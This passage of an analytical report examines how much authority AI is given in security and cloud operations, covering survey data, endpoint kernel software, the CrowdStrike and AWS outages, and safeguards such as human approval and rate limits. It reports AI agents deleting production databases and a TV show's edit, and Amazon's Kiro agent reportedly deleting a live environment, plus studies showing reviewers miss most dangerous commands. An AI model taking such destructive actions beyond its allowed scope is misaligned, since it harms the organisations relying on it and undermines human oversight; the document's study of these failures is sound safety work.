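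Agreement in principle also runs well ahead of permission. In Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security*, 84% of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate its basic tasks. Kohgadai comes closest to asking about permission by risk:

- 13% keep AI to read-only triage.
- 44% let it recommend actions that a person carries out.
- 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically.
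- 13% extend this to medium-risk actions.

In total, 43% of respondents let AI take some action automatically, and none granted it full unsupervised autonomy. For closing alerts, 57% require a person to review every verdict first. By contrast, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* found that only 14% let AI take remediation actions independently. Much of the gap is probably due to wording, since "low-risk actions" sounds much safer than "remediation".

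Adoption figures are even higher, but they are weaker evidence of how much authority AI has. Absolute Security's *The State of Enterprise Cyber Resilience Research Series* surveyed about 1,000 American and British CISOs. It found that 83% were piloting or running agentic AI in security operations, while 4% described themselves as broadly autonomous.

Security staff also sometimes use AI tools before their organizations have set rules for them. In a separate SANS survey of 444 people working in security operations, 36% had made AI or machine-learning tools part of a defined workflow, while another 43% used them outside one (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Cyware reported that 32% of organizations had clearly defined guardrails for AI security tools and another 56% were still developing them.

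Managers may not know how informal this use is. In the SANS AI survey, 36% of practitioners said their organization had a formal AI risk program, compared with half of a separate group of 57 security leaders. The two groups may work for different organizations, but if some practitioners don't know their organization has a program, they are unlikely to be following its rules.

### Exclusion lists and the targets attackers want

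An exclusion list names accounts and machines that automatic response must leave alone. In Defender, a security administrator can exclude user accounts, network addresses and device groups, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. A company might list its payment server, the account that runs its nightly backups and its most senior administrators. If an attacker takes over any of them, a person has to respond.

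The argument for a list is that mistakes on these assets do the most damage, and wrongly disabling an administrator's account may lock out the only person who can reverse other mistakes.

Exclusions can cover more or less than an organization intends. Excluding a device group also affects Defender's ordinary automated investigation and cleanup on those machines. Excluding an account doesn't protect it from responses triggered by custom detections, according to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*. An excluded administrator could therefore still lose access because of a rule the company wrote. Microsoft also warns that a script that keeps all current employees' accounts enabled could re-enable a stolen account during an attack.

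The main objection to excluding a company's most important assets from automatic containment is that attackers want those same assets, so the company turns off containment where it may need it most. Domain controllers, the servers that manage logins and accounts on a Windows network, are one example. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware in more than 35% of cases.

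Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, adds that alerts on critical machines are more likely to be real because those machines have less routine activity. If a suspicious remote command produces 99 harmless alerts for each real one on laptops, but only three on domain controllers, an alert has a 1% chance of being real on a laptop and a 25% chance on a domain controller. If the thresholds from the payment-server example applied, 25% would be enough to justify blocking selected traffic (20%) but not isolating the server (80%). The argument is weaker for machines like the payment server, where frequent releases and maintenance scripts cause a lot of unusual but harmless activity.

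Fenigshtein, writing for Microsoft, says the company's special handling of critical assets stopped attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it was triggered, and made weak signals sufficient to act on in another 40%. The post doesn't give the number of incidents. It also doesn't say how often the system acted on a critical machine by mistake, which a company deciding on exclusions most needs to know.

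I think the objection is mostly right about domain controllers. Defender automatically isolates only workstations, so excluding a server mainly gives up the narrower blocks, which do less harm when they are wrong. The best candidates for exclusion are one or two emergency administrator accounts not used day to day. They give staff a way back in if an attacker triggers a lockout, and any unexpected login to one justifies waking someone up.

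## Endpoint security software: installed base and kernel privileges

Security tools can block a program or isolate a laptop automatically because endpoint security software already runs on the machine, often with more privileges than the user has. On Windows, part of that software usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Vendors can also update the software on all their customers' machines at once. In July 2024, one faulty file sent out by CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Microsoft has since built a way for security products to work outside the kernel, which should make such crashes rarer but does not reduce the products' remote control over machines.

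### Why security software runs in the kernel

Ordinary programs, such as a web browser, run in user mode. Each has its own memory and has to go through the kernel to open a file or start another program. If a serious error occurs in the browser, the operating system closes it and everything else keeps running. Kernel code has full access to the machine, so a serious error there could damage anything, and Windows stops the whole computer when one occurs.

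Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why vendors have accepted this risk. Some malware loads before any user-mode program, so a security product has to start even earlier. Windows lets certain security drivers, programs that run in the kernel, load early in startup. The kernel can also notify a driver whenever a program starts or a file changes, and let the driver block the action before it happens. An intruder with administrator rights can switch off most user-mode programs, but a kernel driver is harder to disable. Drivers can also inspect heavy network traffic faster.

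A security product can get most of the benefits of kernel access with only a little kernel code. Microsoft suggests keeping a small component in the kernel to collect data and block actions, and running everything else in user mode, including the code that reads new detection rules. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's kernel driver read those rules itself.

The three main desktop and server systems handle this differently:

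| | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| How products watch the system | Kernel drivers, or Microsoft's user-mode interface since November 2026 | Apple's user-mode interface, introduced in 2019 | Kernel modules, or small checked programs called eBPF |
| If the vendor's code reads invalid memory | A driver crashes the computer, but a user-mode program only crashes itself | The security product crashes | A module can crash the computer, but the kernel should reject an unsafe eBPF program before running it |

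eBPF programs still run inside the Linux kernel, but the kernel first checks that they can't read memory they shouldn't. Microsoft rebuilt its Linux product around eBPF and says it uses less than 1% of processor capacity in 95% of deployments.

CrowdStrike's faulty file didn't affect Macs or Linux machines, but it was only for Windows, so this is little evidence of whether their designs are safer.

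### What the console can do

Staff block programs, isolate devices and send other remote commands through a management console, usually a website. Microsoft's console also offers live response, which lets an analyst open a session on a remote computer and run commands. Administrators can also control updates. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers can install the latest version of its sensor (the program on each machine) or stay one or two versions behind.

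Many of these commands work on a group of machines as easily as on one. An administrator could isolate 5,000 laptops in a few minutes to stop ransomware from spreading, but doing so on a false alarm would be very expensive.

A customer's console reaches only that customer's machines, while the vendor sends new versions and detection rules to every customer's machines through its own channel. An AI agent working in one company's SOC could therefore shut down that company, but it would need access to the vendor's systems to cause an outage like CrowdStrike's.

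### How many machines each vendor reaches

Analysts mostly measure this market by revenue, which is a poor guide to how many machines run the software. The research firm IDC put Microsoft's share of revenue from "modern endpoint security" at 28.6% in 2024, up from 25.8% in 2023. Gartner valued the endpoint protection market at $18 billion in 2026 and estimated that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together held about 40% of it, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026).

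The 11-point difference between the two figures is not a reliable estimate of CrowdStrike's share, because the firms that produced them probably count different products. IDC had already put CrowdStrike at 17.7% in the year to June 2022, ahead of Microsoft at 16.4%, and CrowdStrike has grown quickly since. IDC also uses more than one market definition. It valued modern endpoint security at $8.6 billion in the year to June 2022 and "corporate endpoint security" at $13.1 billion in calendar 2022 (IDC, 2023). In the larger market, the top six vendors (Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Trend Micro, Trellix, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks) had 55.2% of revenue, up from 48.7% a year earlier.

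Company accounts can set an upper limit on CrowdStrike's share of the endpoint market. Channel Dive reports that CrowdStrike's revenue was $4.8 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, which would be 27% of Gartner's $18 billion if it all came from endpoint products. The true share must be lower, because the company also sells cloud and identity security. By July 2026, 51% of its subscription customers used six or more of its products, according to CrowdStrike (2026). In November it agreed to buy Zscaler, a network-security company, which will make its total revenue an even less accurate measure of its endpoint sales.

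SentinelOne (2026) reports $1.218 billion in annual recurring revenue, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 7%. MarketBeat reports that products other than endpoint security made up more than half of the company's bookings in fiscal 2026, so its share is probably closer to 3–5%.

Customer counts are even less informative about reach. In July 2026, SentinelOne had 1,715 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, but that figure excludes its smaller customers. A customer can also be anything from a dental practice with five computers to a bank with 200,000.

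The best device figure for any of these vendors comes from the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike's software must have been on more devices than that, because the file reached only Windows machines that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during a 78-minute window. The window opened just after midnight in New York and at 5 a.m. in London, when many office computers were off. If the file reached half of CrowdStrike's Windows machines, the company was protecting 17 million of them, plus Macs and Linux servers.

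Microsoft's reach is far larger by this measure. It said 8.5 million was less than 1% of all Windows machines, which implies a total of more than 850 million, and Windows comes with Microsoft Defender Antivirus switched on. But many of these machines are household computers, which no SOC can isolate. The number that companies manage through Defender's console is much smaller and harder to estimate. Microsoft also sells Defender in bundles with other software, so analysts must decide how much of the price to count as endpoint revenue.

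| Vendor | Revenue | Customers or devices |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28.6% of IDC's market in 2024 | Antivirus on by default in Windows, which ran on more than 850 million machines in 2024 |
| CrowdStrike | 17.7% of IDC's market in the year to June 2022, and less than 27% of Gartner's in 2026 | More than 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024 |
| SentinelOne | 2.8% of IDC's market in the year to June 2022, and less than 7% of Gartner's in 2026 | 1,715 customers paying at least $100,000 a year |
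| Top six together | 55.2% of IDC's broader corporate market in 2022 | |

IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes a fragmented market in which no vendor dominates and shares vary with customer size. A vendor with a modest share of the whole market can therefore protect most of the computers in one industry.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its Windows sensor in two ways. New versions of the sensor, which include its AI models, go first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can delay them. CrowdStrike also sends detection rules separately through the cloud, so that the sensor can look for a new kind of attack without a new version. In July 2024 CrowdStrike didn't release these rules in stages, and customers had much less control over them than over new versions.

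The fault dated from February, when version 7.11 introduced a type of rule meant to catch attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For months this made no difference. The first four rules had a wildcard in the 21st place, meaning that any value would match, so the sensor never looked for the missing input. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there. Then, at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st place. The crash happened in five steps:

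1. CrowdStrike's validation software compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed them.
2. Sensors around the world downloaded the rules in a file called Channel File 291.
3. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor looked for a 21st input. It read past the end of its list of 20 and treated whatever it found there as a memory address.
4. The address was invalid. Because the error happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.
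5. When the computer restarted, it loaded the driver and the same file, and could crash again.

The sensor had no check to stop it from reading beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike added one six days later.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. This protected machines that connected later, but computers stuck in the crash loop couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, and their owners couldn't repair them from the console. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the repair, which was to start the computer in safe mode, where only essential components load, and delete the file. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million by hand would take more than two million hours. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

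The affected machines were a tiny share of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, writes that the outage hit governments, critical infrastructure and Fortune 500 companies and caused billions of dollars in damage.

No AI agent caused the outage. CrowdStrike's engineers write its detection rules, and conventional software checked these two. The rules are separate from the sensor's AI models, which had a safer release process.

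But the outage does show how quickly one mistake can spread through a vendor's update channel. The file hit an average of nearly 110,000 machines a minute. The machines failed together because they ran the same code and received the same file. A company with a backup server in another city would have lost both servers if both ran the sensor. An AI agent that could publish detection rules would have the same reach, and so would an attacker who broke into the vendor.

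Human approval might not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes, because the error was in code written months earlier and an engineer reading the new rule would have seen a valid rule. A test with a specific value in the 21st field would have found the error, and a staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

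CrowdStrike has since started releasing detection rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. The drawback is that a rule against a new attack takes longer to reach the last machines.

### Microsoft's way out of the kernel

Microsoft and the security vendors began planning changes to Windows in September 2024. heise online's *Resilient Windows* (2025) reported that Microsoft would stop allowing antivirus software into the kernel. So far, Microsoft has released an alternative to kernel drivers for vendors but hasn't banned the drivers.

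The alternative is the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft announced a private preview for vendors in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) and made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), a security product in user mode can have Windows report activity involving files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks shared system resources). The product can then have Windows block an action. Microsoft maintains the code that interacts with the kernel. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to get the computer running again if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

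Eight vendors have announced products that will use it:

| Expected release | Products |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint |
| First quarter of 2027 | CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection, Microsoft Defender (preview) |
| First half of 2027 | SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One |

*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests it plans to keep its driver. Most companies will therefore still have third-party security code in the kernel in 2027.

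Vendors have had technical reasons to resist moving their products entirely out of the kernel. Sophos has argued that a modern security product generally needs the access kernel drivers provide, because it has to see activity almost immediately and stop harmful actions before they happen. CrowdStrike wrote after the outage that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work with no kernel driver.

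The new platform partly resolves this objection, since user-mode products can now block actions as well as observe them. It's less clear how well it deals with malware that loads before user-mode programs start. Microsoft's description of the first release also doesn't mention network traffic, which many vendors collect through kernel drivers. Windows offers protected processes, which other programs can't easily stop, to protect user-mode products from intruders with administrator rights. Vendors will want to see how well these processes resist real attackers before they give up their drivers.

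Microsoft also sells Defender in competition with the companies that will depend on its interface, so it could give Defender better data or earlier access to new features. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved the major vendors in the design to avoid accusations of favoring Defender. Microsoft might still gain customers if Windows becomes secure enough without extra products. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* quotes one person, Snyder, who could see less need for third-party endpoint tools if Microsoft's own were powerful enough.

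### What leaving the kernel would change

If CrowdStrike's sensor had read Channel File 291 in user mode, the same error would have crashed the sensor but not Windows. The computers would have lost some protection, perhaps for an hour or two, and an intruder could have exploited that. But flights would have left on time, and CrowdStrike could have sent a corrected file without anyone visiting each machine.

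A user-mode product can still stop a computer from working by blocking the wrong thing. If a faulty rule classified a vital part of Windows as malware, Windows might block it at the product's request. Microsoft's recovery mechanisms should help if the computer then can't start, but they wouldn't necessarily help if the rule blocked a hospital's records program while Windows itself ran normally.

The console would also keep its powers. Isolating 5,000 laptops, deleting a file or running a command requires a program with high privileges on each computer involved, but that program doesn't have to run in the kernel. A mistaken isolation is easier to repair than the 2024 crashes were, because an isolated computer keeps its connection to the security service and staff can release it remotely. A mistaken command to delete files could be worse, since the computers would stay online and carry it out.

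Leaving the kernel doesn't slow down a vendor's updates either. Since late May, Microsoft has been moving updates for Defender's detection and response software out of the monthly Windows security update, and they don't usually require a restart (Microsoft, 2026). Vendors can therefore fix defects sooner, but each extra release could also introduce new ones, so staged release remains important whether or not the code runs in the kernel.

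### Which powers AI can use

AI already uses several of these powers without approval for each action, though this AI is often a learned model rather than an agent. CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, contains models that identify and stop threats on the machine itself.

| Power | AI that uses it | Who decides each time |
|---|---|---|
| Search security data | AI agents, including Microsoft's triage agent | The agent |
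| Close an alert | Microsoft's triage agent | The agent |
| Block a program | Learned models in the sensor | The software, within the customer's policy |
| Isolate a workstation | Microsoft's attack disruption | The software, at high confidence |
| Tighten security settings | Microsoft's predictive shielding | The software |
| Run commands through live response | Microsoft describes this as a tool for analysts | An analyst |
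| Send detection rules to every customer | None in CrowdStrike's 2024 account | The vendor's engineers |

Gartner judged in June 2026 that generative AI features in endpoint products mainly helped with administrative work, such as summarizing incidents and finding documentation, and that few security teams had adopted them. Some products released since then may do more. Blackpoint Cyber's agent can already contain compromised accounts, but through cloud services rather than software on a computer.

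An AI agent can gain more of these powers without a new product from the vendor. Many consoles accept commands from other software, which is how a SOAR playbook can isolate a machine. If a customer gives an agent the playbook's credentials, the agent can isolate machines too, and may be able to isolate all of them unless the customer has set a limit.

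## Approval, access limits and rollback, and how they fail

Teams put several safeguards on changes to live systems, such as a cap on how many machines an agent may isolate. Most of these safeguards are older than AI agents. They work best against mistakes that show quickly and are easy to undo, and worst against deletion, because a single command can do all the harm. Human approval is supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss, but in one test with 1,053 people, reviewers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands.

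### Six safeguards on production changes

Narrow access rights limit what an agent can touch. If the agent that manages the payment service can only restart that service and roll back its releases, it can't delete the customer database, however badly it misreads an incident. But it could still cause an outage with a permitted command, by restarting every copy of the payment service at once.

Another safeguard is to have one person or program propose a change and someone else approve it. The approver may notice that a command names the production database, which customers use, instead of the test database. But if the proposer and approver rely on the same outdated diagram, both will probably miss the same mistake. The safeguard also fails if an engineer asks an agent for a repair and then approves the agent's proposal, because no second person has seen it.

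A staged release sends a change to a small share of machines first. CrowdStrike didn't use one for its faulty file in 2024. Staging catches crashes and other faults that appear quickly, but it can miss rare ones. If a new version mishandles one payment in 10,000 and the first stage processes 5,000 payments, there is a 61% chance that the fault doesn't appear during that stage. Some changes can't be staged, such as deleting a shared database, which affects all its users at once.

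Rate limits cap how many changes an agent can make in a given time. With a limit of 20 restarts an hour, an agent that tried to restart 400 servers would get through only 5% in the first hour, and someone might stop it before it reached the rest. A command that deletes a whole database counts as one change, so a rate limit wouldn't prevent it. Limits also slow urgent work. At 50 laptops an hour, isolating 5,000 to stop ransomware would take more than four days.

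Automatic health checks test a service after a change and raise an alarm, or trigger a rollback, if it stops responding or returns errors. They miss faults that they don't measure, so a payment service that charges every customer twice may respond quickly and pass every check.

Rollback corrects bad code and settings if the old version still exists and can read the current data. It can't recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or bring back deleted records.

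### Deleted data and backups

A team can roll back a program because it keeps a copy of each version. But database records change all day, and the only complete copy may be the live one. If an agent deletes the payment records at 15:00, rolling back the payment program will not restore them.

A backup from 03:00 would restore the records as they stood then. The company would still lose 12 hours of payments, or 6,000 records at 500 an hour, unless it also kept a log of every change since the backup. A replica, a second live copy that takes over if the first machine fails, usually doesn't help because it copies the deletion within seconds. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't access, since an agent that can delete the database may be able to delete the backup with the same credentials.

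Several agents deleted production data in 2026. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The agent had access to the production server, and the backup failed, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). An agent without permission to delete production data couldn't have caused any of these losses.

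Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, or other irreversible harm. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly recovered, so these figures probably overstate how often the damage is permanent.

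### Does approval amount to review?

Approval fatigue and automation bias can both turn approval into a formality. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can affect decisions from the first request.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment Anthropic commissioned on its coding agent, Claude Code. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected this command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

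Fatigue could explain why the share of commands testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed 83% early on. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Engineers responsible for a real payment service might do better.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result among people outside the software industry, who supervised an imaginary assistant for a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and took about eight seconds per action.

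The two tests differed in ways that probably matter. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Requests to change a production system are usually technical and harmless, so they more closely resemble the commands in Anthropic's test.

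Even careful developers seem to skip this check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

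Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without careful review. A diff gives the approver something specific to check, while a command's name often doesn't reveal what the command will do.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of surveyed practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. It is sensible to check a request to delete a file more closely than a request to read one, as long as the request makes clear which it is.

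According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. They may be approving requests without reading them, but the high rate could also mean that most requests are fine. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to single commands, though they may also reject plans over taste rather than safety.

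A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is safe. For example, a team might switch its Azure agent to Autonomous mode because staff have approved every restart for a month, but the staff may have approved those restarts without evaluating them.

### 200 requests in an eight-hour shift

An approver who gets 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks or other work. If approving is only half the job, that falls to 1.2 minutes. If properly checking a rollback of the payment service takes ten minutes, 200 such requests would take about 33 hours, or more than four shifts.

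The approver would finish all 200 in under half an hour if each took eight seconds, as it did for Yan's participants. A manager who judged the work only by response times might rate it as excellent.

Suppose four of the 200 requests are dangerous and arrive at even intervals, and the approver catches 17% of those among the first 50 requests and 5% of the rest, like Anthropic's testers. The overall rate is:

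(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%

On about seven shifts in ten, the approver would catch none of the four.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives another reason this job is hard. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences. A dedicated approver would avoid some of that conflict but would know less about the task.

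Asking less often would give the approver more time for each request. If fixed rules handled 180 routine requests, the approver would have 24 minutes for each of the other 20. Nobody would review the 180, so the rules would have to be good. Fewer requests may not produce better decisions either. Yan let another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps they felt that setting the rules had already made them safe.

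Another remedy is to have software do the checking. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both the testers and the check would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

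### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in conventional software and involved no AI agent. The software updated DNS records, which tell programs what network addresses a service uses, for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. An automatic clean-up deleted a plan of those addresses that was still in use.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. A planner regularly wrote new plans for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, called the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. The outage began when two of these copies interfered with each other:

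1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began applying it unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
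4. The second Enactor's usual clean-up deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's DNS record empty.
5. With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply a new one.

Starting at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m.

A human approver would probably not have prevented this. Applying a plan that had passed its check and deleting an obsolete one were both routine, and the service had hundreds of thousands of DNS records to maintain. Checking the plan's age again just before writing it would have made the error much less likely. A rule against publishing an empty record for a major service might have stopped it altogether.

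Restoring the records didn't end the outage. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a kind of lease on each one, and it couldn't while DynamoDB was down. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the software, which cleared the queues.

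A safeguard then made the problem worse. AWS's load balancers used automatic health checks to remove faulty machines, but new machines were going into service before their network settings arrived, so some healthy ones failed the checks. The system removed them, put them back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes removed them again. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic removal and the connection errors stopped. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

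AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove after failed health checks. Health checks are themselves a safeguard, and the limit would contain the effects of their errors.

### Kiro and the interruption of December 2025

Two months later, a much smaller AWS interruption did involve an AI agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to a live system. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

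Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the brief interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted AWS about it. Amazon argued that a person or any other developer tool with the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem.

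The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do, because in both the engineer had broad access and no separate approver. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools got the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval.

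Amazon is right that the access settings made the interruption possible, but they don't explain why an agent would delete a working environment to repair it, if that is what happened, and neither does Amazon's reply. An engineer might have done the same, or might have hesitated before deleting something customers were using. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it didn't think correcting one role was enough.

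The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Bad advice from an old wiki

An agent that has no permission to change anything can still contribute to an outage. In March 2026, some customers couldn't check out or see prices on Amazon's shopping site and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 people logged problems on the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed a software deployment.

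The Financial Times then reported that an internal Amazon document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. According to Fortune (2026), someone deleted that reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Amazon said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say whether this was the outage with 22,000 reports.

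If Amazon's account is right, limiting the tool's access would have made no difference, because the engineer carried out the advice. The engineer may have shown automation bias, though someone reading the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake. Western Governors University's agent found useful documents that staff had overlooked, but an agent that can do this can also find instructions that staff had rightly stopped using. False data in logs can also mislead an agent.

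### People also cause outages

Defenders of AI agents can point out that production systems failed regularly before agents had access to them. AWS lists seven major outages between August 2019 and October 2025, all before it released the first preview of its own operations agent. Tian and colleagues cite a cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration caused many of the serious incidents. After the Kiro report, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

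This evidence shows that human-run systems fail, but not whether agents make more or fewer mistakes than people. A list of the largest outages leaves out thousands of smaller ones, and a bug may come from a person, a program or both. The error behind the October outage, for example, was in automation that people had designed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many changes agents made.

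Agents could have a lower error rate than engineers and still cause more outages. If engineers make 1,000 changes a month and five cause outages, their error rate is 0.5%. If agents make 10,000 changes and 20 cause outages, their rate is 0.2%, but the company has four times as many outages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra changes achieve and how bad the outages are.

Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These figures don't show how common such harm is across all sessions. People may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

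### Loss of skill

Engineers may become less able to step in as agents take over routine repairs. If an agent resolves 81 of a team's 100 incidents a year, the engineers practice on only 19, and those are likely to be the hardest. In October 2025, AWS's engineers had to work out a recovery that no procedure covered. That kind of work depends on knowing how the system normally behaves, and engineers learn much of this from ordinary faults.

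Direct evidence about operations staff is scarce. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Students are still learning, so experienced engineers may lose less. But a new engineer who joins a team with a good agent may never learn to diagnose a memory leak without the agent.

Some developers already try to prevent this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. An operations team could do the same by letting engineers diagnose one routine incident in ten before they see the agent's answer. Those repairs would probably take longer, so the team would have to choose incidents where a delay does little harm. The team could also check the agent's answers against the engineers' independent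 diagnoses.

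## Estimating the share of actions taken without human approval

Nobody has published a count of the actions that AI takes without human approval in cloud and security operations. The share for a single company can be close to zero or above 99%, depending on the definition. For consequential changes chosen by AI agents, weak evidence suggests a share between 5% and 40%.

### Choices that decide the answer

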